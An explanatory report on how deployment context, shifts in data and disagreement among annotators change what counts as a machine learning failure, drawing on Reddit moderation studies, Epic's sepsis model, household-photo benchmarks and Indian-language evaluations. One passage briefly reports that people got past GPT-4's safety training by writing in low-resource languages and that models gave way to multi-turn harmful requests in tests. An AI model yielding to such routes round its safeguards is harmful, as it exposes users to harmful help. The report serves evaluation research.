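# How deployment context and stakeholder knowledge shape what counts as a machine learning failure

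## What does it mean to say that a machine learning model has failed?

A machine learning model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that engineers wrote by hand. It takes an input, such as a photograph, a comment or a question, and returns an output. Saying that the model has failed means that an output, or something that followed from it, fell short of a standard. This standard is called the failure criterion, and people in different settings hold different criteria.

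Reddit hosts more than two million forums, called subreddits, each with its own rules. Some ban diet advice and others allow it, as Suresh, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) note in *Kaleidoscope*. Suppose someone posts "Cut out bread for a month and you'll feel better" in a forum that bans diet advice and in a home-cooking forum that allows it. A moderator would remove the comment from the first forum and leave it up in the second. If both forums run the same moderation software and it lets the comment through, the software has made a mistake in the first forum and behaved correctly in the second, even though the comment and the output are identical.

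Suresh and colleagues use "context" to mean the setting that shapes what counts as a model failure. It may be a geography, a physical or online community, an organisation or an institution, and the people in it bring their own experiences, goals and ideas of failure. A deployment context is a setting where people use a model, including the setting's rules, data and working routines.

### The basic terms

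The forum's software is a classifier, a model that sorts each input into one of a fixed set of categories, here "remove" and "keep". An input's label is the answer people have recorded as right for it. A classifier with two categories can raise a false alarm (a false positive), here by flagging a comment that should stay, or miss a case (a false negative), here by passing a comment that should go. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, produces text in reply to text, so one input may have many acceptable outputs.

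Evaluators measure how often a model errs by running it on a test set, a collection of labelled inputs kept out of its training. Accuracy is the share of those inputs for which the model's output matches the label. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) divides a prediction benchmark, which uses such a test to compare models, into four parts: a stated problem, a standard dataset split for training and evaluation, a metric (the scoring rule) and a public ranking of models. One of its examples is MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Current methods classify about 99.87% of them correctly, and researchers consider the problem solved.

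People provide the labels and decide what to test. A stakeholder is anyone who uses a system, is responsible for it or is affected by it. Chancellor (2022), in *Towards Practices for Human-Centered Machine Learning*, gives the example of face recognition at an airport. The obvious users are the traveller and the customs agent who reads the result, but the stakeholders also include bystanders the camera may capture, people whose photographs are in the training data, perhaps without their consent, and travellers who refuse the technology. A domain expert, such as a forum moderator, nurse or recruiter, knows the setting or subject from work or experience and need not know machine learning.

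### Contextual risk

Evaluators usually treat a test score as an estimate of expected error, the average error a model would make over an endless supply of new inputs. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify this step. The test data must be independent of the model, each item must be drawn separately from the same source, and there must be enough items. Even then, the score supports claims only about that source, so a score on data from one forum supports a claim only about that forum.

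Adding a subscript *c*, for context, to the standard formula for expected error makes this dependence visible. The contextual risk of a model *f* is

$$R_c(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P_c}\left[\mathrm{loss}_c(f(x), y)\right]$$

Here *x* is an input, *f(x)* is the model's output and *y* is the right answer by the standards of context *c*. *P_c* is the mix of inputs and right answers in that context, meaning how often each kind of comment turns up and what the moderators there would decide about it. loss_c measures how bad it is, in that context, to return *f(x)* when the right answer is *y*, and is zero when the output is correct. E is the average over *P_c*. A model that never errs therefore has a risk of zero.

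An invented example shows how each part can change separately. A classifier flags every insult and nothing else. Four forums use it, and a false alarm carries a penalty of 1 in all of them.

| Forum | Diet comments per 1,000 | Diet advice banned? | Cost of each missed case | Accuracy | Contextual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home cooking | 100 | No | 1 | 100% | 0 |
| General health | 100 | Yes | 1 | 90% | 0.1 |
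| Programming | 2 | Yes | 1 | 99.8% | 0.002 |
| Eating-disorder recovery | 100 | Yes | 10 | 90% | 1.0 |

The home cooking and general health forums differ only in which answers are right. The programming forum has a different mix of inputs from the general health forum, so the same blind spot almost never matters there. The recovery forum has the same comments and the same ban as the health forum, so accuracy is 90% in both, but its moderators consider a missed piece of diet advice ten times as harmful, which makes the risk ten times as high.

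Moderators' real decisions vary in a similar way. In *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model for each of dozens of subreddits, using its removed and surviving comments. They then used each model to score words and phrases from 0 to 1 by how strongly they pointed to removal. "Trump" scored 0.58 in r/politics and 1.00 in r/Games. "Russian" averaged 0.56 across subreddits but reached 0.96 in r/politics, where users were accusing one another of being Russian spies. These scores are not removal rates, since removed comments made up half of the training data, while moderators on Reddit typically remove about 5% of comments. The comments date from 2016 and 2017.

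The same study suggests that a community's written rules are a poor guide to which decisions it considers right. Kim and colleagues measured how well several models reproduced moderators' decisions, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both false alarms and missed cases. A model trained on each subreddit's own record scored 0.81, while the same kind of model trained on records pooled across subreddits scored 0.73. ChatGPT scored 0.70 when the researchers told it only the subreddit's name and 0.68 when they added the official rules.

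Rules also vary with the forum's subject, though not uniformly. *Reddit Rules and Rulers* (2025) found that news-sharing communities were 1.58 times as likely as others to have rules about links, while few communities of any kind had rules that mention bans. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025) cites earlier work that distinguishes norms that hold across all of Reddit from those shared by a group of subreddits or specific to one.

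Whether a language model's response counts as a failure can depend on who is asking. Advice to try fasting carries little risk for a healthy adult but serious risk for someone with an ulcer or an eating disorder. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) examined 15,555 health conversations from the full ChatGPT histories of 1,252 volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Another language model rated the safety of each response from 1 to 7, first using only the last few exchanges and then with a profile of what the user had disclosed in earlier conversations. Without the profile, roughly one in five conversations fell in the high-risk band, a rating of 3 or below. Adding the profile raised that share by 13 to 17 percentage points, and about one in four of the conversations that had looked safe turned out to be unsafe for the person asking. Fitness advice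 went from being among the safest-looking topics to among the riskiest.

A language model, not a doctor, made these judgements, and they measure risk rather than injury. One author read 128 of the conversations rated high-risk and found a concrete fault in every one, but did not look for dangerous answers that the judge had passed. It is also unclear whose failure this is, because the profile contains what the user typed on earlier occasions, which the model being judged may not have seen when it answered. A user harmed by the advice has reason to call it a failure either way, while an engineer might locate the fault in how the product stores and retrieves past conversations.

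*Safe for Whom?* (2025) reported the same pattern with invented users. Judges who knew nothing about the user rated the advice 5 out of 7, or safe. When they learned that the user was highly vulnerable, the rating fell to 3, or somewhat unsafe. For users of low vulnerability it stayed at 5 or rose to 6, so knowing the context can also show that a response is safe when it would get a lower rating on a cautious general test.

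### What happens after the output

Contextual risk covers a model's outputs but not what people and institutions then do with them. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) distinguish first-order effects, such as whether an output is accurate or toxic, from second-order effects, the longer-term consequences of people using the system. In their view, the biggest weakness of benchmarks is arguably that they cannot account for how people interpret and act on a model's output.

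Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, consider a hypothetical publicly owned railway that wants software to rank applicants for jobs as rail controllers. The software's scores affect hiring, but so does the order in which applications appear on screen, because busy recruiters may default to the names at the top. Two railways could buy the same software, attract the same applicants, and agree on who is suitable and what a bad ranking costs. Their contextual risk would be identical. But if recruiters at one read every file and recruiters at the other read only the first ten, the two railways would still hire different people.

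The railway's own staff might ask about more than the ranking, such as whether the tool saves time or creates rework, whether employees rely on it so heavily that they lose skills, and whether it shifts liability onto frontline workers. Holmes and colleagues propose turning each worry into a construct, a quality defined precisely enough to observe, before choosing a metric. They also warn evaluators against crediting or blaming the model for results that came from workflow or incentives. Both papers rely on reasoning and examples, and neither measures how often a model with good scores later does badly because of the organisation around it.

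### What evaluators have usually measured

*Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) examined how researchers tested models before chatbots became widespread. It sampled 200 papers from leading conferences held between 2017 and 2021, half on language and half on computer vision. Of the 195 that evaluated a model, 76 reported accuracy or a closely related metric, and most of the other common metrics also did little to distinguish between kinds of error. Test data came from the same source as the training data in 175 papers and from elsewhere in 53, with some papers using both. Only 31 reported whether differences between models were statistically significant, and only 26 gave error bars. None analysed fairness between groups of people.

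Hutchinson and colleagues distinguish evaluations of a learning method, which aim to find out which method learns better, from evaluations of an application, which aim to predict what will happen when a model is used in a particular setting. A single score on test data from the same source as the training data suits the first aim. Problems arise when someone uses the same methods to decide whether to install a model, because accuracy measures fitness for use only if six assumptions hold.

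Two of the six assumptions fix parts of the contextual risk formula in advance. An evaluator who takes the validity of the test data for granted treats the test set as if it came from *P_c*. An evaluator who treats all failures as equivalent sets the loss at 1 for every mismatch, so labelling a photograph of a person as an animal counts no more than an inoffensive mistake. A third assumption, that one can abstract from context, reduces the setting to inputs and a single true answer for each. Defining *y* separately for each context lets the true answer vary between contexts, but it still allows only one right answer within a community and leaves out feedback between the model and the people around it.

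Contextual risk also rests on the remaining three assumptions. It judges a model only by its consequences, so it does not account for a developer having taken the training data without consent. It expresses every harm as a number and averages across people, although some harms may not share a scale. It also ignores the input once the model has produced an output, an assumption that Hutchinson and colleagues call input myopia. If the loss depends only on *f(x)* and *y*, a vision system that misses a pedestrian on the pavement has made the same error as one that misses a pedestrian crossing the road. Letting the loss depend on *x* too would fix this last problem. The other two are reasons not to treat a low contextual risk as sufficient grounds for using a model.

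Later surveys cover different kinds of paper, so they can't be used to show a trend, but they give little sign that ordinary practice has moved towards taking context into account. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks published between 2018 and 2024. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, in which an answer counts only if it agrees with the recorded one. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. The comparable share in the 2022 sample was between 16% and 29%, depending on how many papers reported both significance tests and error bars. However, 53.4% of the benchmark papers offered some evidence that they measured what they set out to measure.

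Many evaluations also still treat all errors as equally bad. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common metric for two-category classifiers at ICML, a general machine learning conference, and at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability, with a share above 50% at both. At CHIL, a health conference, the most common metric measured how well a model ranks cases. Flores and colleagues point out that a court judging a sentencing model by accuracy would treat wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad.

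Researchers increasingly evaluate text generation with an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's outputs. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. The share using an LLM judge rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, while the share using human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over the whole period. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked the judge against human evaluation. An LLM judge can accept many wordings where exact matching accepts one, but its standard comes from its instructions and training. Unless its grades are checked against the judgments of people from the deployment setting, nobody knows whether that standard matches theirs.

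Developers of general-purpose models have a practical reason to test them without a context, because they do not know where their customers will use them. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) studied 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 sources that appeared after release. On a scale of detail from 0 to 3, reporting on social impacts averaged 0.77 for developers and 2.64 for outside evaluators. Developers' reporting on bias had also declined over time. One interviewee told them that "bias is very contextual" and that no evaluations existed for it. Reuel and colleagues observe that testing a finished application requires knowledge of its setting, which the developers of the underlying model often lack. Moderators, nurses and recruiters have that knowledge but seldom have the tools to test a model with it. Suresh and colleagues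 built their Kaleidoscope system to provide such tools.

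## Why does a model that works in one place fail in another?

The same model can give different results in two places because it receives different inputs, even if people in both places agree on which answers are right and how serious each error is. Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build or test a model and the data it receives in use.

The simplest shift is a change in the mix of cases. Take a model that gets 95% of common cases right and 60% of unusual ones. At a site where 90% of cases are common, its overall accuracy is 91.5%. At a site where only 40% are common, accuracy falls to 74%, with no change to the model. If *w_c* is the share of common cases at site *c*, then

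$$\mathrm{accuracy}_c = 0.95\,w_c + 0.60\,(1 - w_c)$$

A site that needs 90% accuracy can work out that at least about 86% of its cases must be common, but only if it has separate scores for common and unusual cases. A published average of 91.5% doesn't show those scores.

The calculation assumes that common cases are equally difficult at both sites, and that unusual cases are too. It also can't account for kinds of cases missing from the test. If poor lighting in a clinic spoils the photographs for an eye-screening system, as happened in Thailand, the system's scores on clear photographs don't help much in predicting how well it will work there.

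### Household photographs

In an early measurement of distribution shift, *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) tested commercial object-recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai, along with one model built from public data. They used Dollar Street, a set of photographs of everyday items from 264 homes in 54 countries that also records each household's income. They dropped abstract categories such as "most loved item", leaving 117 categories. A system got a photograph right if human reviewers thought any of its top five guesses matched the recorded label.

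Accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for homes with incomes below $50 a month than for those above $3,500, and all six systems showed the same pattern. Accuracy was also about 15 points lower for items from Somalia or Burkina Faso than for items from the United States. The systems labeled soap in a Nepalese home as bread, cheese and other foods, while their labels for soap in a British home included "sink" and "soap dispenser".

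DeVries and colleagues point out that household items look different across countries and appear in different surroundings, as when a toothbrush is kept in a home without a bathroom. They also mapped three popular image collections and found few pictures from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia relative to their populations. Collectors had usually searched the web in English, and searching for the same words in Hindi returns different pictures.

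Part of the gap came from the labels, though. In a poorer home, the item recorded as a "refrigerator" might be a pot for keeping things cool. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (Nwatu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) relabelled a larger version of Dollar Street by function, so that a bed and a straw mat were both described as an object that provides a place to sleep. A language model compared the original labels with the objects in the photographs and found mismatches in about 38% of cases. With the new labels, the gap between high- and low-income homes shrank by a median of 6 points for CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. Those 6 points can't be subtracted from the 10 points of 2019, because the models and the measure were different. But the smaller gap suggests that some of the "errors" were reasonable descriptions of what was in the picture.

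More accurate models did not close the gap in performance between regions. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023) compared 98 models of varying accuracy on ImageNet, the standard test of object recognition. On Dollar Street, a worldwide collection of household objects, accuracy rose almost twice as fast for European homes as for African ones, so the gap between them more than tripled from the weakest models to the strongest. Some widening was likely, because a model that recognises almost nothing in any region can't have a large gap. On GeoDE, a similar collection, better models showed no clear improvement in the regional gap. In early experiments, retraining only a model's last layer on more representative images cut the gap by over two-thirds on both collections.

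### A sepsis model in different hospitals

In sepsis, the body's severe reaction to an infection damages its organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a US health-software company, sells hospitals a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic built the original version using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals then adopted it.

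*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, in 2018 and 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. The model missed 67% of these cases while raising alerts on 18% of all stays. Its AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

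Michigan's patients may not account for the whole drop, because the researchers also changed the definition of sepsis. According to Karandeep Singh, a co-author of the study, in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had relied on billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Singh's team used a definition closer to that of federal health agencies and left out alerts that came after a clinician had acted. In the contextual risk formula, both the inputs and the right answers changed, and the study cannot separate their effects.

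A later comparison of nine hospitals, covering more than 800,000 encounters from 2020 to 2022, comes closer to isolating the effect of differences between patients. Michigan Medicine reported in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple health conditions were more common, possibly because sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in people who are already very ill.

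But less specialised settings were not always easier. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston. The alert caught only 14.7% of sepsis cases within its six-hour window, and half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after it had begun. The researchers suspect that their patient population, which was mostly Hispanic or Black and on lower incomes, contributed to these results, but they did not report accuracy by group, so this remains a guess. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across outside validations of the original model.

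In 2022 Epic released a second version that hospitals can retrain on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had retrained it. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original model, which ran in the background. The new version did better at every site, but its performance still varied a good deal between sites.

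| Health system | AUROC, version 2 | Score that catches 60% of sepsis cases | Share of flagged encounters with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan used Emory's alert threshold of 37, it would catch well under 60% of its sepsis cases. The two weaker results came from large referral centres, where patients tend to be sicker and more sepsis begins after admission. Every site had retrained the model, so the study can't show how well the vendor's original version works. More than 100 organisations were still using that version in August 2025.

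Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, separated the two effects that the Michigan study had mixed. They ran the second version silently at the Mass General Brigham hospitals and compared the same scores with three standard definitions of sepsis. AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 depending on the definition, a spread almost as wide as the one between the four health systems. When they kept one definition and looked at predictions for the next eight hours, AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. A model can therefore receive quite different inputs within the same hospital.

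### Knowledge, language and safety

A chatbot may do worse in one country than in another because it lacks facts about that country, handles the local language poorly or behaves less safely in that language. These problems need different remedies, but a single score can mix them together.

Gaps in models' regional knowledge are easy to find. In *BLEnD-Vis* (2025), models that handle both images and text correctly answered 74% of cultural questions about the United States, but only about 47% of those about Algeria or North Korea. *BHASHABENCH V1* (Devane, Nauman and colleagues, 2025) allows comparison by both subject and language. It collects 74,166 Indian exam questions, in English and Hindi, on law, finance, agriculture and Ayurveda, a traditional system of medicine. On the English questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 79% in law and 63% in Ayurveda. Its scores in Hindi were about 8 points lower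 in each subject. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 scored 21 points lower in law in Hindi than in English.

The English set is more than twice the size of the Hindi one, so the questions are not matched, and some of the language gap may come from differences between the exams. The models are also old. Still, the results show that which model is better can depend on the subject. In Ayurveda, GPT-4o scored 7 points higher than gpt-oss-120b, an open model from the same company, but in finance it scored 16 points lower.

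Giving a model the missing facts does not always remove a regional gap in its performance. *MultiGlobeQA* (2026) tested nine models on 46,060 geography questions covering 201 countries and territories. Even when given the correct facts, every model scored lower on low-income regions than on high-income ones. Comparing raw scores would be misleading because the questions about high-income regions included more of the hardest types, which is the site-mix problem within a benchmark. The main bottleneck was spatial calculation, and no model got more than 68% of answers exactly right, even with the facts and computing tools.

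Evidence on safety behaviour in India is much thinner. India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published *Inspect India Evals* (2026), a set of six tests that cover knowledge in 16 languages, social bias including caste, harmful requests in Indian languages, and fraud involving national systems such as Aadhaar, the biometric identity scheme. The ministry cites earlier research in which people got around GPT-4's safety training by writing in languages with little training data, so the need for such tests is plausible. But its own pilot covered five open models with only five samples per test.

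All five models refused every direct harmful request. In a separate test that built up to the request over three turns, they resisted only 40% to 80% of attempts. Even the perfect score on direct requests is weak evidence, because a model that complied with a quarter of them would still refuse five in a row about 24% of the time. Five prompts also cannot show whether the models refuse reliably in each language. The knowledge results were just as noisy. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0% in English and 60% in Gujarati, which is hard to explain except by chance.

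Only the test on national digital services produced a statistically significant difference. Gemma 2 27B and Sarvam-M, an Indian model, each passed all five cases, while DeepSeek-R1 14B passed one. The result only just met the usual threshold for significance, and the ministry did not correct for running several comparisons. A model could fail a case either by helping someone to fake an Aadhaar check or by refusing to explain how to enrol, so DeepSeek-R1's score of 20% could reflect either fault or both. The ministry describes the numbers as indicative and recommends at least 50 samples per task. Neither its test questions nor Devane and colleagues' exam papers show what people in India would themselves choose to ask. Samiksha, a benchmark that communities there helped to build, starts from that question.

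### Do larger models remove the problem?

Larger and more general models may reduce these failures, but the improvement can be uneven. *STAMP* (2026), which proposes a way to predict how models will do on unfamiliar data, reports that the models that did best on ImageNet also tended to do best on Dollar Street photographs. The better models gained accuracy at every income level, so a poorer household would be right to prefer them, but the gains were larger, in percentage points, for richer households.

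In the two-site example, a new model can improve accuracy at both sites and still widen the gap between them. Suppose it raises accuracy from 95% to 99% on common cases and from 60% to 62% on unusual ones. Overall accuracy then rises from 91.5% to 95.3% at the site with mostly common cases and from 74% to 76.8% at the other, so the gap grows from 17.5 to 18.5 points. The mix of cases affects a site's overall accuracy unless the model is equally accurate on all of them.

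Whether a larger model does better in a language seems to depend on how much of that language was in the training data. *Language-Conditioned Visual Grounding with CLIP Multilingual* (2026) tested whether a smaller and a larger version of CLIP picked out the same part of an image when prompted in another language as when prompted in English. In the larger version, results for Arabic and Chinese, which are well represented in the training data, were closer to the English results, while those for Basque and Luxembourgish were further away. The gap between languages with plenty of data and those with little widened from 0.114 to 0.143 on a scale from 0 to 1. The English result can itself be wrong, however, so matching it does not guarantee a correct result.

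Devane and colleagues' results for Google's Gemma 2 family are similar. On the law questions, the versions with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) scored 38%, 58% and 65% in English, and 30%, 43% and 52% in Hindi. The largest did far better in Hindi than the smallest did in English, but it had a wider gap between the languages, at 13 points compared with 9 for the smallest.

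Newer general-purpose models show regional gaps too. *GeoAgent* (2026) tested five, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on working out where they were by moving through street-level photographs. They did better in developed regions. Photo quality does not explain the gap, because the images from developing regions were just as sharp, slightly newer and rated marginally higher in quality. The models tested were mostly cheaper ones, so the gap may be a different size in the strongest systems of late 2026. But the results give a buyer no reason to skip a local test just because a model is large.

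### Stating the conditions

Engineers who build automated vehicles specify an operational design domain, the conditions in which they have designed the system to drive, such as particular areas, weather, road types and traffic. A good safety record inside that domain does not show that the vehicle can drive safely outside it, such as in snow or in another city.

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that this applies to any AI system in use, and that the conditions of a test are "part of the claim itself". Their main example is California's reports on disengagements, which occur when control of an automated test vehicle passes back to a human. Companies choose their own routes, vehicles and testing strategies, so a firm that tests on quiet roads can report fewer disengagements than a rival that tests a better system on harder roads. Crash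 counts have a similar weakness if nobody records the miles driven. One study did account for mileage, comparing 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars with human benchmarks, but its conclusion still applies only to similar places and conditions.

This position paper offers no measurements of its own, and Lin and colleagues say the approach needs more study outside driving. It looks hard to apply to chatbots, because a company can keep its cars within an approved area, but a general-purpose chatbot will accept almost any question in almost any language.

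Narrower systems are easier to describe in this way. Epic, for example, advises against relying on its second sepsis model's scores in the first hour of care unless a blood count is available. In Wong, Currey and colleagues' study, that condition excluded about 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan, because hospitals differ in how quickly they can draw and process blood. To judge whether the model will work there, a hospital needs the vendor's list of conditions and a count of its own patients who meet them.

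## How do communities come to disagree about the right answer?

In the contextual risk formula, *y* is the right answer by one community's standards, but the labels in test sets seldom come from that community. A developer usually pays several people, called annotators, to judge each comment, and uses the majority's answer as the label. Models learn from these labels, and evaluators measure accuracy against them.

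Google's Jigsaw unit built a popular toxicity dataset this way, with 4 to 10 annotators for each of its 1.8 million comments (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021, *The Disagreement Deconvolution*). Any model trained on those labels then applies the annotators' standard wherever it is used. Detoxify, one of the two moderation models that Suresh and colleagues tested, was trained on crowd ratings of Wikipedia comments. By 2023 people had downloaded it about two million times, so it may be running on forums whose members had no say in those ratings.

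A majority vote does little harm when almost everyone would give the same answer, as they would about whether a photograph contains a cat. But in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), 85% of comments rated for toxicity drew some form of disagreement. A majority label is the same whether the vote was five to none or three to two, and it doesn't record who was outvoted, even if the two dissenters were the only annotators from the group under attack.

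Annotators disagree more about some distinctions than others. In HateXplain, a dataset whose annotators sorted posts into hateful, offensive and normal, *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that 42.6% of all disagreement was between "hateful" and "offensive". This is moderately more than the third expected if disagreement were spread evenly over the three possible pairs of categories. But a forum that removes hateful posts and allows merely offensive ones has to make this exact distinction.

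### How 95% can become 75%

Suppose a test set has 100 comments, each labelled "remove" or "keep" by majority vote, and a community disagrees with the majority on 20 of them. A model matches the majority label on 95 comments, and its five errors are all among the 80 undisputed ones.

| | 80 undisputed comments | 20 disputed comments | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the majority's labels | 75 | 20 | 95 |
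| By the community's labels | 75 | 0 | 75 |

On the disputed comments, the model is wrong for the community every time it agrees with the majority. If its five errors had fallen there instead, the community would have counted them as correct, and its accuracy would have been 85%. In general, let *d* be the share of comments in dispute, *e* the model's error rate by the majority's labels, and *o* the share of comments that are both in dispute and errors by the majority's labels. With two categories,

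$$\mathrm{accuracy}_c = 1 - d - e + 2o$$

A published score gives only *e*. To find *d* and *o*, someone has to ask the community to label a sample.

Better models don't solve this problem. A model that agreed with the majority on all 100 comments would still agree with this community on only 80. A model that agreed with the community on every comment would score 80% on the public test, 15 points below the model that serves the community worse.

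### Telling slips from convictions

Some of those 20 disputes might come from mistakes. Annotators get tired, misread a comment or click the wrong button, and a developer would be right to discard such labels. One way to detect them is to show the same person the same comment again later, since someone with a lasting opinion should give the same answer both times.

Gordon and colleagues turned this idea into an estimate. They define a person's primary label as the one that person would give most often if they labelled the same item many times without remembering their earlier answers. Let *p* be the chance that any single answer differs from it. With two categories, a person contradicts themselves only when exactly one of two answers is a slip, so the rate of self-contradiction *r* is

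$$r = 2p(1-p), \quad \text{which gives} \quad p = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2r}}{2}$$

The Jigsaw data contain about 100,000 repeated labels. On comments that between 55% and 60% of annotators called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which puts *p*, the chance that any one label is a slip, at about 17.6%. Correcting for slips turns a vote of 60 to 40 into a split of roughly 65 to 35, so about a third of the annotators still appear to disagree with the majority.

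The test detects inconsistency, which isn't quite the same as carelessness. It misses people who click "not toxic" on everything or consistently misunderstand the instructions, because they never contradict themselves. Someone who changes their mind, however, looks careless. Developers therefore also need other checks, such as looking for people who answer implausibly fast. The comment itself can also cause disagreement. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, points out that language is often ambiguous, so two careful readers can understand the same sentence differently.

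### Scores after counting disagreement

After removing labeling slips, Gordon and colleagues compared each output with the estimated opinion of every annotator instead of with a single label. They first did this for a hypothetical model that always gives the majority's answer and so would score 100% on an ordinary test.

| Task | Accuracy after counting disagreement |
|---|---|
| Choosing which sense of a word a sentence uses | 99.7% |
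| Naming the object in a small photograph | 91.1% |
| Rating adult content on web pages | 79.5% |
| Judging whether a news article is credible | 62.6% |

They also re-scored a real toxicity classifier trained on the Jigsaw data. Its AUROC, the ranking measure used in the sepsis studies, fell from 0.97 to 0.73, and the share of toxic comments it caught fell from 83% to 50%.

These numbers are approximate. Where a dataset had no repeated labels, the researchers estimated slips from patterns across annotators. On the Jigsaw data, where they could try both methods, the imaginary model's AUROC was 0.73 with repeated labels and 0.81 with the estimate. The credibility result relies on the estimate and on only 50 articles. Still, the difference between recognising word senses and judging credibility is too large for the choice of method to explain.

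The classifier is long out of date, but a newer one would have the same ceiling because a single decision can't satisfy people who disagree. The ceiling also applies to a crowd of individuals rather than a community. A forum whose members mostly agree with the crowd's minority could find the classifier far worse than the re-scored figure suggests.

### What moderators remove

Annotators answer a question that a researcher wrote, while moderators apply a standard that developed in their forum. In *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018) describe norms as emerging from interaction over time and say that moderators sometimes write them down as rules later. To find these norms, they collected 2.8 million comments that moderators of 100 large subreddits removed between May 2016 and March 2017.

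Moderators of different forums rarely judge the same comment, so the researchers could not compare their decisions directly. They trained one classifier per forum, as Kim and colleagues did later, and had all 100 classifiers predict whether their own forum would have removed each comment. Then they grouped forums whose classifiers made similar predictions, and three readers worked out from sample comments which norm each kind of removal reflected.

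They identified eight norms that held almost everywhere, 21 that groups of forums shared and 15 specific to single forums. Nearly all the forums removed racist and homophobic slurs and personal attacks. Moderators of r/AskReddit, a general question-and-answer forum, also removed comments that only said thanks, and moderators of r/askscience removed personal anecdotes and diet advice. Forums applied one of the near-universal norms in opposite ways. Most removed hostile political comments about Donald Trump, but some removed those supporting him and others removed those opposing him.

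The evidence that standards differ is stronger than the evidence for any particular norm. The comparisons rest on predictions by classifiers whose average F1 was 0.71 even on data with equal numbers of removed and surviving comments. The readers saw comments without the surrounding conversation, and they could not name a norm for 32 of the 100 topics they examined. The data also did not separate removals by people from removals by automatic filters.

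Fiesler, Jiang and colleagues studied 100,000 subreddits in *Reddit Rules! Characterizing an Ecosystem of Governance* (2018) and found that written rules are also partly local and partly shared. Even forums with the same rule may apply it differently. Suresh and colleagues give the example of "be civil", which communities interpret in different ways.

### Who finds a chatbot's answer unsafe?

Developers of chatbots face the same problem when they ask people whether an answer is safe. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) collects safety ratings of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. In the more detailed of its two sets, 123 people in the United States each rated all 350 conversations by answering 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar concerns. The researchers dropped 19 raters for poor work, such as giving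 every conversation the same rating. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, the rating counted as "unsafe".

About 60% of the remaining ratings were "safe" and 33% "unsafe". The crowd's majority label differed from that of in-house safety experts on 34% of conversations. The expert said "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" on 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened on 4%. These experts write the rating guidelines and oversee safety evaluations, so their labels reflect an organisation's standard. A developer who tested the chatbot against one set of labels would get quite different results with the other, though the gap doesn't show which side was right.

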